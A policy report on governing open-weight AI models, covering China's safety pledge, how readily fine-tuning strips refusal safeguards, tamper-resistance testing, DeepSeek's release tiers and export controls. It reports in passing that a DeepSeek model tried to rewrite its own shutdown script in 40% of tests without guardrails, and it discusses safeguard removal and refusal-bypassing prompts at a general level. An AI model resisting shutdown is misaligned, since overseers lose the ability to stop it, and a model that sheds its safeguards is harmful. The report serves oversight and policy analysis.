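To measure the American closed models' full ability, the testers had their external safeguards switched off, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. The assessment mentions no such step for Kimi K3, so the gap between what ordinary users could do with Kimi K3 and with an American model was probably smaller than the scores suggest.

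The evaluation shows that Kimi K3's refusals of hacking requests were missing or very weak. Because the institutes tested only hacking and did not try to remove any safeguards, it does not show how the model responds to questions about pathogens or how easily someone could change those responses.

Other open models besides Kimi K3 also help with cyberattacks. CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2's record on safeguards and security "mixed" and found that it helped develop attacks. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), one DeepSeek model complied with all of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The article argues for American action against Chinese developers, but the finding comes from a government test. OpenAI found that its own gpt-oss did not refuse hacking tasks either, so the problem is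 not limited to Chinese models.

Developers may have a good reason to let a model help with some hacking, since a security team may need that help to find holes in its own network. But a signatory that allows this can't count trained refusals among its safety measures against hacking. Filtering is also a poor fit for this hazard, so the developer has to rely mainly on deciding whether and when to publish the weights.

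### One altered copy is enough

When a safeguard does exist, most attackers can simply wait for someone else to remove it and share the result.

Suppose N groups try to remove a safeguard from a model, and each has the same small chance, p, of succeeding and publishing the altered copy. If their results are independent, the chance that none of them does this is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

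If 5,000 groups each have a one in a thousand chance of removing the safeguard and publishing a copy of the model, the chance that at least one does so is about 99%. On average, five groups would publish a copy, so the safeguard almost certainly fails even though it holds against 999 of every 1,000 groups.

| Chance per group (p) | 500 groups | 5,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | Almost 100% |
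| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 5% |

These numbers are invented, and the formula simplifies by assuming that all groups are equally capable, that other people can find the altered copy, and that the copy works well.

The most doubtful assumption is that each group's chance of success is independent of the others'. All the groups face the same file, so if the safeguard is sound, they may all fail. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody can break it, and otherwise each group has a two in a thousand chance of succeeding. The average chance per group is still one in a thousand, but the chance that at least one of 5,000 groups produces a public copy drops from 99% to about 50%. On the other hand, if one group publishes its method, the others become more likely to succeed. The calculation is hardly necessary for ordinary refusals, because Casper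 and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Making safeguards harder to remove still gains time. Suppose the one-in-a-thousand chance applies to a whole year and the groups keep trying at a steady rate. On average, five copies would then appear each year, the first after about ten weeks. If a stronger safeguard cuts each group's chance to one in ten thousand, the average wait for the first copy rises to two years. By then defenders have had time to fix many of the weaknesses the model could exploit, and its abilities are probably no longer exceptional. UK AISI suggests that developers can also make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. The safeguard also stops people who would give up after one attempt.

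Once an altered copy is public, however, other users don't have to pay to remove the safeguard, only to run the model. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. That keeps many amateurs from running an altered copy themselves, though somebody with the hardware could sell them access. Durable safeguards may therefore matter most for models small enough to run on a good home computer but capable enough to be dangerous.

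### Is there a test that a pledge could cite?

A pledge could require signatories to show that their safeguards withstand tampering, but there is no accepted test for this. Hossain and colleagues write that there is "no standard approach to evaluate tamper resistance", and Casper and colleagues find that no existing set of tests covers the full range of changes a user could make.

The choice of test can reverse the result. Hossain and colleagues tried a defence called Booster on a small Qwen model from Alibaba. After a weak attack of at most 64 steps, the model scored 0.56 for harmful answers without the defence and only 0.07 with it. After a full-strength attack, the defended model scored at least 0.82. If Redpine and Greywater both released the defended model, and Redpine reported the first test while Greywater reported the second, Redpine's model would look far safer even though both reports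 were true.

TamperBench is probably the closest thing to a test that a pledge could name. Its code is public, and it applies the same attacks and scoring to every model. But its designers have used it mostly on models with up to 8 billion weights, and not yet on filtered models. A fixed list of attacks also goes out of date, and a company that knows the list can prepare for exactly those attacks. Casper and colleagues warn that weak testing encourages developers to build superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations. Broader testing would help but costs more, since testers have to retrain the model many times.

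Any safe can be broken into eventually, so laboratories that certify safes rate them by how many minutes they withstand a stated set of tools. A pledge could require a comparable statement for each safeguard, covering the kinds of changes the testers tried, how many steps and examples they used, how many attempts they made, and how much of its general ability the model kept. The statement should also say who did the testing, since outsiders have often broken defences that looked strong in their developers' own tests. UK AISI recommends giving auditors full access to the model, because they can't assess the effect of changes to the weights if they can only send the model questions.

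Such statements would let outsiders compare Redpine's safeguard with Greywater's, but they would not establish how much resistance is enough. O'Brien and colleagues ask whether their own 10,000 steps are enough and don't settle on an answer. Casper and colleagues doubt whether anyone yet knows how to make a model resistant enough for the safeguard to be a meaningful barrier. For now, a pledge can reasonably require companies to report how long a safeguard lasted and under what attack, but any minimum it set would be a guess.

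## Who can be held to a pledge, and how could anyone check?

CAICT counted 22 signatories of China's AI Safety Commitments by January 2026, five more than at the launch. Its report doesn't name the new signatories, so it is unclear whether Moonshot AI is one of them. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. By late November it had also published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-source model in the world according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). If Moonshot hasn't signed, the commitments' clause on open-sourcing does not apply to that model.

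The signatories are also specific legal entities. In the China AI Industry Alliance's published list, ByteDance appears only through its cloud business and China Telecom through an AI subsidiary. The commitments do not mention affiliates, so a group could publish a model through a sister company and argue that the clause didn't apply. The embarrassment of arguing this in public may be enough to deter companies, but a sentence extending the commitments to affiliates would have ruled the argument out.

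### What 18 companies disclosed

In July 2025, seven months after the launch, 18 companies published 43 examples of how they carry out the commitments, which CAICT collects on a website. The examples CAICT mentions include the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, safety risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures, but not measures for open-sourcing. Open-sourcing measures also have no category of their own, because the disclosures are organized by the six commitments and the open-source clause is only part of one sentence in the first.

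The 18 companies gave 43 examples, which averages fewer than two and a half each, for six commitments that each contain several promises. The companies also chose what to show. A company that described its emergency procedure in detail but left out how it prepares weights for release would still count among the 18.

Disclosures like these are useful mainly because outsiders can later hold a company to them. Suppose Greywater, the more careful of the two hypothetical companies, discloses that it tests an altered copy of every model before release. If a former employee then reveals that it skipped the test, outsiders can point to a specific public promise that Greywater broke. Without such a revelation, readers have to take the disclosure on trust. CAICT treats checking as a task for the future, and suggests that tests and cooperation with third parties could ensure that disclosures are true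 and that the practices work.

### The dispute over a second round

Observers disagree about how serious the Chinese pledge is. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers commentary written after the July 2025 conference in Shanghai, describes the revised Framework as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek and others were "conspicuously absent". A reader replied publicly that this was highly misleading, saying that the supposed second round was AIIA's plan for future work, which companies naturally had not signed yet, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first round.

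CnAISDA's members launched the Framework, and CAICT presented it together with a university and research institutes. The published text has no list of company signatories, so the lack of a DeepSeek signature is not evidence that the company had backed out of anything. Calling the Framework a "work plan" is not quite accurate, since it consists of seven commitments in the same form as the original six.

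Two other criticisms in the article do not depend on this misreading. One is that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. This may be out of date for Z.AI, which has since helped write a risk management framework for open-weight models. The other is that CnAISDA, which AI Frontiers describes as mainly China's voice in international discussions, had no staff or budget of its own and was not set up to do significant independent testing. If that is still the case, it can't check whether a signatory has kept its promises.

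### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

Better evidence about DeepSeek became available on 3 December 2026, when the company published a 12-page summary of its risk management policy. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek now requires one approval to offer a model as a hosted service and another to publish its weights. A model can therefore pass the first review and fail the second.

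*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes the second review, in which DeepSeek tests every model it plans to open-source for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek runs these tests without the filters that protect its hosted service, then places the model in one of three levels for each danger.

- L1 models are less capable in that area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish them once they pass the applicable safety assessment.
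- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. They need further analysis, safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the leading closed models. The committee may approve publication only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and a red line, and DeepSeek records this internally.

Removing a provider's guardrails can greatly change a model's test results. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reports. A company that tested only its hosted service would have found only the lower rate.

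The policy is far more specific than the clause DeepSeek signed in 2024, but L1 has the weakness of any test based on marginal risk. Whenever a rival publishes a more capable model, DeepSeek can publish a more capable one under its lightest review. The committee that decides is also made up of DeepSeek employees. It has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it invites outside experts when it considers them necessary. An outsider can check whether DeepSeek has published a model, but not how large the safety margin was. 刘 observes that it remains to be seen whether companies will strictly follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

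### Tests, auditors and outside grades

CAICT runs the closest thing to an official test of the Chinese signatories' models. With more than 30 other organisations, it built the AI Safety Benchmark, which has over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. CAICT has over 15,000 items for coding models alone, in nine programming languages. Its testers are willing to report poor results. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, they found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

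The benchmark is less useful for checking the open-source clause. CAICT invites companies to register for its 2026 assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so Redpine, Greywater's less careful rival, can choose not to register. CAICT's example attacks, such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text a model reads), work through the model's input. They don't include retraining the weights, which is the attack that matters most for an open release. CAICT also concedes that the industry has no agreed set of safety tests and that results from different institutions are hard to compare.

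CAICT is in an awkward position because it drafted the pledge, collects the disclosures and tests the models, but answers to a ministry that wants more open releases. Özcan and colleagues divide the governance of open-weight models among builders, evaluators and enforcers. CAICT does much of the evaluation under the Chinese pledge, but no one enforces it.

The United States has chosen private auditors. The six companies that signed the White House Accord are due to have outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026. An auditor with enough access could learn things no benchmark reveals, such as whether the company tested the final weights or an earlier version, and whether anyone on the safety team objected to the release.

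But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. Press accounts of the Accord mention no duty to publish the reports. Financial auditors can check a company's books against accounting rules the company didn't write, but the standards for these audits haven't been written yet and will come partly from meetings of the signatories. Until there is a standard for open releases, an auditor can confirm only that Meta followed its own procedure, and the public may not learn whether it did.

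Other outsiders grade companies without asking permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. DeepSeek had already signed the Chinese pledge, and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments. xAI signed the White House Accord two months after the grades came out. The grades cover safety in general, so a failing grade does not establish that a company broke a particular promise. But the grades do suggest that customers can learn little about how careful a company is from the fact that it signed a pledge.

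### How 16 companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive study of whether companies had kept their 2023 commitments to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They used only evidence that the 16 signatories had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and disregarded leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

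| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| Nvidia | 50% |
| Apple | 13% |

The 16 companies averaged a little over 50%. The seven that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the scores partly reflect what companies were already doing, and they can't show how much the pledge changed anyone's behaviour.

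Companies scored lowest on protecting their unreleased weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. A company with good security could still score zero, because companies had not promised to publish their security practices and have good reasons to keep some details secret. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators based on public documents, so companies can evidently disclose some information without helping thieves. The scores do not cover weights that companies released on purpose.

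The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies got the points automatically because they made no models that produce either. If China's open-source clause were scored the same way, a signatory that never publishes weights would pass. Redpine would also pass, because a virus scan counts as a safety measure.

Wang and colleagues blame vague wording for much of their own initial disagreement. They recommend that a commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also recommend that it target companies in a particular part of the supply chain and that the public be able to verify it, for instance through a report six months after signing. AIIA came close to meeting this last recommendation, since its signatories published their examples after seven months. The White House created no monitoring mechanism.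 The open-source clause states neither a goal nor what would count as evidence.

### One model after release

Even a complete and accurate record of what a company did before releasing a model would not show what happened to the model afterwards. Suppose Greywater publishes a model in March, and in June a researcher finds a sentence that stops it from refusing requests. The table shows what Greywater can still do.

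| Where the model is | What Greywater can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greywater's page on a sharing site | Number of downloads | The files and the model card | New downloads from that page |
| Mirrors (copies on other sites) | Public copies it happens to find | Nothing | Some copies, if the site agrees to remove them |
| Derivatives | Those that people publish and label | Nothing | Some public copies, as with mirrors |
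| Hosts | That they offer the model, but not what users ask it | Nothing, unless a contract allows it | Little, unless the licence or a contract allows it |
| Users' own machines | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Greywater uploads a corrected version within a week. The maker of a phone app could send the correction to every phone, but a set of weights is just a file, with no built-in way to fetch a new version or send usage logs to the developer. Copies of the March version therefore stay in use.

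By June, other people have uploaded the March version to other sites. Hugging Face is the best known, but AtomGit and other Chinese platforms have over 11 million registered users, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Whether Greywater can demand the removal of these copies depends on its licence. DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them as long as they keep the copyright notice. If Greywater used the same licence, it could ask the sites for help but could not accuse the uploaders of a breach. A stricter licence would give Greywater grounds to complain, but the company would first have to find each copy, and the uploader could repost it under another name.

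Derivatives are harder to follow because there are so many of them. Cheung and Wang, citing a US congressional commission, report that people have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. If one Alibaba employee spent an hour checking each, the job would take about 50 working years. The count also excludes derivatives that companies keep on their own servers. Most derivatives are presumably harmless, but some are important, such as a recent model that Singapore's national AI programme built on Qwen.

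Greywater's correction does not reach models already built from the earlier version either. If a travel company retrained the March version on its booking conversations, it has to repeat the training on the June version and test the result to get the correction. Someone else may have built another model on the travel company's without knowing that Greywater was involved. This is largely why CAICT considers simple back-end safeguards hard to apply to open source.

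Hosts can notice misuse much more easily than Greywater can. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it ran out of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, other companies could offer the model too, and only they could see what their own customers asked it to do.

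AIIA already treats cloud providers as the main point of control for the safety of AI agents, and it collects their best practices and runs security tests, AI Safety in China reports. The same approach could work for open-weight models, because several signatories of the 2024 pledge run large cloud services. They promised to manage risk throughout deployment, and hosting another company's model is a form of deployment. The pledge may therefore apply to some uses of Kimi K3 even if Moonshot never signed it.

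A person who runs the model on their own machine also avoids the host. Few people can do this with the largest models. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run China's most advanced models on a scale that would threaten the country's security. But governments, banks and armed forces have enough. A built-in recall switch would take away one of their main reasons for choosing open weights, and a skilled user could probably remove the switch.

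### Tracing harm to one release

Suppose somebody breaks into a water company's control system in September, and the police suspect the attacker used an AI model. To hold Greywater responsible, they would have to show that the attacker did use one, that it came from Greywater's release, and that the attack would have failed if Greywater had taken better precautions.

Attack code is hard to trace to the model that wrote it because it doesn't normally carry the model's name. CAICT recommends hidden watermarks in AI-generated content that investigators could use to identify the model's version and its user. But if separate software adds the watermark, someone running a downloaded copy of the model can leave that software out. CAICT also notes that labels stored alongside a file are easily lost when people compress or edit the file.

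If the police seize the attacker's computer, they can examine the model itself. Its origin could still be uncertain if it mixes several models that strangers have retrained repeatedly. Even an unaltered copy could have two possible sources, as in the earlier example, where Redpine and Greywater published identical weights.

The third point may be the hardest. Greywater could honestly argue that the attacker could have used another open-weight model of similar ability, and that somebody might have removed a precaution such as stronger refusals. Investigators will therefore rarely be able to show from an incident alone that a company broke its pledge, and a company that took no precautions will rarely be held responsible for the harm.

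### A clause that an outsider could test

It is much easier to check what a company did before release. China's clause could be rewritten around that, with numbers that are only illustrative here:

> If they plan to publish the weights of a model that exceeds an agreed score on a public test of general ability, including a model altered from another developer's, the signatory and its affiliates will:
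>
> 1. at least 60 days before release, publish the highest scores they will accept on named tests of hacking, biological and chemical ability;
> 2. test the final weights without external filters, and test a copy retrained to remove its refusals, with at least the budget that AIIA sets for models of that size;
> 3. give a tester chosen by AIIA full access to both versions, and let the tester publish its conclusions;
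> 4. keep the weights private if either version exceeds any of these score limits, whatever other companies have released;
> 5. publish with the weights the test results, the number of attempts, the name of any parent model and a fingerprint of the files;
> 6. answer fault reports within 14 days and keep a public list of confirmed faults for two years.

The minimum score exempts a small speech model for a washing machine. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files, which changes if anyone alters them, so a reader can confirm that the tester examined the same weights the company released.

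Developers already do some of this. DeepSeek's new policy includes tests without filters, and OpenAI tested an altered copy of gpt-oss. The fourth term follows Özcan and colleagues' principle that a developer should open a model only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated. The present clause instead requires a critic to show that the company's measures were inadequate.

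Redpine would fail on the first day, because anyone could see from its one-page model card that it published no limits for hacking, named no outside tester and never made an altered copy. Outsiders could also repeat the public tests on the downloaded weights and compare their scores with the company's. They can't do that with a closed model, which the provider may change from week to week, so in this respect a promise about open weights is easier to check.

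| Term | How an outsider could check it | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits in advance | Read them and note the date | Whether the limits are low enough |
| 2. Tests on both versions | Repeat the public tests; compare the fingerprint | Private biology questions; attacks that people invent later |
| 3. Outside tester | Read the tester's conclusions | Pressure on a tester that AIIA selects |
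| 4. No release above a limit | Compare the scores with the limits | An equally dangerous model from a company that hasn't signed |
| 5. Results and origin | Look for them on release day | Derivatives by people who never signed |
| 6. Response to faults | Report one and time the answer | Old copies that nobody replaces |

The second and third terms would be expensive, so AIIA or CAICT would have to share the cost with small companies or do the testing for them. Some might still leave the pledge and could then publish their models without any of these tests.

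The rewritten clause would also need a consequence for companies that break it. AIIA could remove them from the list of signatories, which might matter to banks and government buyers, but the commitments contain no procedure for doing so. Hosts and people who modify a model would have duties only if they also signed the clause or a law imposed those duties.

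## Can governments enforce what pledges cannot?

A law can bind companies that never signed a pledge, and a regulator can punish those that break it. But no government can recall model weights that others have already copied. The effect of a law on open-weight models therefore depends on whether it applies before the developer uploads the weights, when a company hosts the model for others, or after someone has used the model to do harm.

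| Where the law acts | What it can stop | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | An upload, or an upload without tests | Weights that are already public; models from countries without such a law |
| At the host | Misuse by customers of companies that run the model for others | Hosts abroad; anyone who runs a private copy |
| At the user | Attackers who expect police to catch them | Attackers whom police can't identify or reach |

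Criminal law already covers the last row almost everywhere, but it is slow. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that in July 2026 a British court sentenced two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider, then aged 18 and 20, to five and a half years each in prison. They had broken into Transport for London's network in 2024. A specialist in juvenile cybercrime explained that the FBI doesn't arrest minors because the United States has no federal juvenile system. If an open-weight model made hacking easier, the number of such offenders would presumably rise before the number of convictions did.

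Governments can act sooner by regulating the companies that host open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes most restrictions on open models, urges policymakers to pay more attention to the firms that provide access to these models. A government can fine a host that ignores a customer who is plainly attacking other people's systems. But such rules don't stop a criminal group that runs a model on its own hardware, so governments that worry about well-equipped attackers have to act before a model is released.

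### What Chinese law already covers

China has regulated hosts since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for the content their models produce, and a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A company that develops a model without offering it to the public is not covered.

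If Redpine, the less careful of the two hypothetical companies, runs a chatbot for Chinese users, the measures apply to the chatbot. If Redpine only uploads the model's weights, the measures arguably don't apply to it, though they do apply to any company that uses the model to offer a service to the public in China. A host in Brazil can offer the same model to Brazilians without approval from Chinese regulators.

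Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules for the upload itself. In May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a three-tier scheme at a meeting convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, as Cheung and Wang report.

1. For basic and general-purpose open-source technology, the developer files a record with the regulator.
2. Strategic and frontier technology has to pass a security assessment and comes under export controls.
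3. Core technology that affects national security in principle stays closed, or opens only to a limited group under strict control.

Another scholar, Huang Li, would add a list of models that nobody may open-source. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the second criterion would cover nearly every good programming model, including many that companies use to repair their own software. That criterion would need a threshold, such as a score on a simulated attack.

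A threshold can also be wrong. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, officials will misjudge some models, and an open model they wrongly approve will spread worldwide. Because officials can't recall an open model after its release but can later approve one they wrongly held back, they have a reason to set the threshold on the cautious side, at least for the few models near the frontier.

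### The Commerce Ministry's meetings with developers

Reuters reported that by July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to CNAS, the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

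*Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from FDD, another Washington think tank, links these talks to Beijing's growing concern about what its own companies' models can do in cyberattacks. Ten days after the Reuters report, President Xi publicly encouraged open source, and ten days later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.

### Webster's account of Beijing's restraint

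Webster asks why officials who could have stopped such releases had not done so by August 2026. He does not think Xi had chosen openness regardless of risk, because the same speech called for security and control. He thinks the government insists on both openness and security but had not yet decided how to balance them. Openness brought foreign customers, goodwill, and attention for start-ups that lack the chips to serve many users themselves.

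He thinks political dissent probably won't lead China to ban open-source models. Chinese users must identify themselves at several points before they can reach a large audience online, so the state could trace a campaign against the Party whether or not its organisers used AI. Cyberattacks are a more likely reason for a ban, but China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers, and a better model increases the threat only from attackers with enough skill and computing power to exploit it. Officials might decide that filtering training data and training models to refuse harmful requests are enough protection against biological and chemical weapons.

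Webster's last explanation is that China trails the American frontier by about six months. If advanced models cause a disaster, Americans should encounter it first, and Beijing would have time to block similar releases.

This is the weakest of the four as a policy, even if officials believe it. Suppose an American closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, and an equally capable Chinese open model follows in July. An incident in April would give Beijing three months to react before the release, but one in September would come two months after the weights went public. The American model also runs behind filters and account checks, which may prevent the incident that was supposed to serve as a warning.

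Webster presents these explanations as hypotheses drawn from conversations with experts. He also points out that companies may close their models for business reasons. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, then returned to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8.

### The export-control draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited or restricted technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the draft's main targets.

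In a published interview, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson explained how the draft treats open releases. A developer would first decide whether the catalogue covers its technology. The catalogue would not cover most AI technology, or technology already made public through an open-source release or an academic paper. A developer that wanted to open-source technology on the restricted list would need a licence but would get it automatically, which the spokesperson described as 即报即出, roughly "report it and it can go". Technology on the prohibited list could not leave China.

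Leaving out published weights makes practical sense, because no export ban could retrieve them. The automatic licence is more surprising, because under Chen's scheme a frontier model would have to pass a security assessment before release. The draft has the same three categories of free export, licences and prohibition, but for open releases the licence is close to a notification. The spokesperson mentioned no tests for dangerous abilities, so Redpine could presumably get its licence without checking whether its model can attack a water company.

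The prohibited list could matter more. It includes AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. The spokesperson said this technology could be used against critical infrastructure and that non-state groups might obtain it. Publishing the next Kimi model could be illegal if the entry covers any general model that can write attack code, but most open-weight models would be unaffected if it covers only tools built for that purpose.

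The narrower reading fits the rest of the draft better. The spokesperson said the controls were precise and limited, and that the ministries wanted to encourage open source. AI-assisted discovery of software weaknesses, which capable general models can also do, is only on the restricted list. Other prohibitions protect the state's own secrets. Among these, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence and core government work.

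Under the draft, foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API without an export licence, because the technology stays in China. But installing the model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export, as ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) also explains.

### What is in force now

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November 2026. One part took effect on the day of publication. Until the final catalogue replaces it, companies have to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. They judge for themselves whether a technology is covered. The requirement also applies to exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October.

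Within a week, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval, which probably overstates it, since the interim duty is to register. According to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, both for open release and for licensing abroad. The ministry therefore now learns of some open models before the public can download them, which neither the 2024 pledge nor the rules on public services provided for.

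Opinions differ on where this leads. A securities analyst told 财联社 that the route abroad for general open models had become clearer, and the founder of a start-up said that companies had been cautious because they had to guess at the limits. In a later CNAS commentary, Vivek Chilukuri sees a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. Both views may be right. Registration is easy today, but a ministry with a list of forthcoming models and a licensing procedure could require a safety test for a licence at any time.

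Even strict export controls would not cover domestic downloads. They are meant to keep technology from crossing a border, so they would not apply to a criminal in China who downloads a model from a Chinese site.

### American controls, from chips to models

The United States has tried export controls on AI models twice. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of advanced closed models to most of the world. The rule exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, two days before companies had to comply.

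The exemption could have had the odd effect of encouraging foreign companies to publish their model weights. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule would have covered the weights of an advanced model trained on American-controlled chips unless the developer made them public, so a company could have avoided American licences by publishing.

The second attempt concerned two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export them to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer. The department has since removed the controls.

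Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two legal novelties. The department treated the model itself as a controlled item and giving someone access to it as an export. China's draft, by contrast, leaves hosted services unrestricted and regulates the transfer of the technology.

Anthropic could obey because it held the only copies. Khawam argues that export controls can still work for open-weight models if they are applied where someone can stop a transfer.

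The way open models are made and distributed suggests three possible targets for enforcement. The clearest is the American developer before publication, when the weights are still on its servers. Officials could require a licence to upload them, but this would depart from the usual practice of leaving published information outside export controls. Chinese legal scholars cited by Cheung and Wang think uploading weights to Hugging Face counts as publication under current American law.

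Governments can also restrict the supply of chips. Limiting a foreign company's computing power can delay its next model, whether open or closed, but does not affect models it has already released. In July 2026 American officials threatened similar measures. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were possible, as was a place on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

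The third point of enforcement is the American companies that host the models. Webster reports that Moonshot and Alibaba have begun asking outside hosts for a share of the revenue. If Washington imposed financial sanctions on Moonshot, an American host could probably no longer pay that share, and many would drop the model. The sanctions would not affect a company that runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 privately.

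These measures would serve different purposes. Kratsios and Bessent were objecting to the copying of American technology, but a Chinese model trained without distillation could be just as useful to a hacker. According to a Just Security article on software exports, controls on open models would also destroy open access by forcing developers to check every recipient's identity, and would still do little about misuse inside the United States.

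### The European Union's exemption and its limit

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest binding law on the subject. It applies to any company, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the European market, including by offering the model's weights for download. Duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

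Developers of open models are exempt from some of these duties. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give detailed information to companies that build on the model, or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a European representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. A developer that charges for the model loses the exemption, so the revenue share that Moonshot asks of hosts may well disqualify its models.

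Lawmakers reasoned that an open model is already transparent. This is only partly true, as CAICT's complaint about missing technical information suggests.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most capable models that could spread widely through society. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. Developers of these models, even those released under an open licence, have to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

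A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 100 billion weights, all in use for every token, and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This model is just over the threshold. If Greywater, the more careful hypothetical company, trained it and published the weights, the company would have to assess misuse by downloaders, because such misuse is a foreseeable result of publishing. Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough indicator of danger. Training on half as much text would lower the estimate to 6 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would no longer apply, even if the resulting model were better at hacking.

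The Act does not forbid developers from publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk, and it sets no numerical limit on the risk. Developers can show compliance by following the Commission's voluntary code of practice, under which each defines the level of risk it accepts. The safety risk baseline in the Chinese pledge is similar, but under the Act a regulator can demand documents, test the model and order the company to do more. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it must still comply with the Act.

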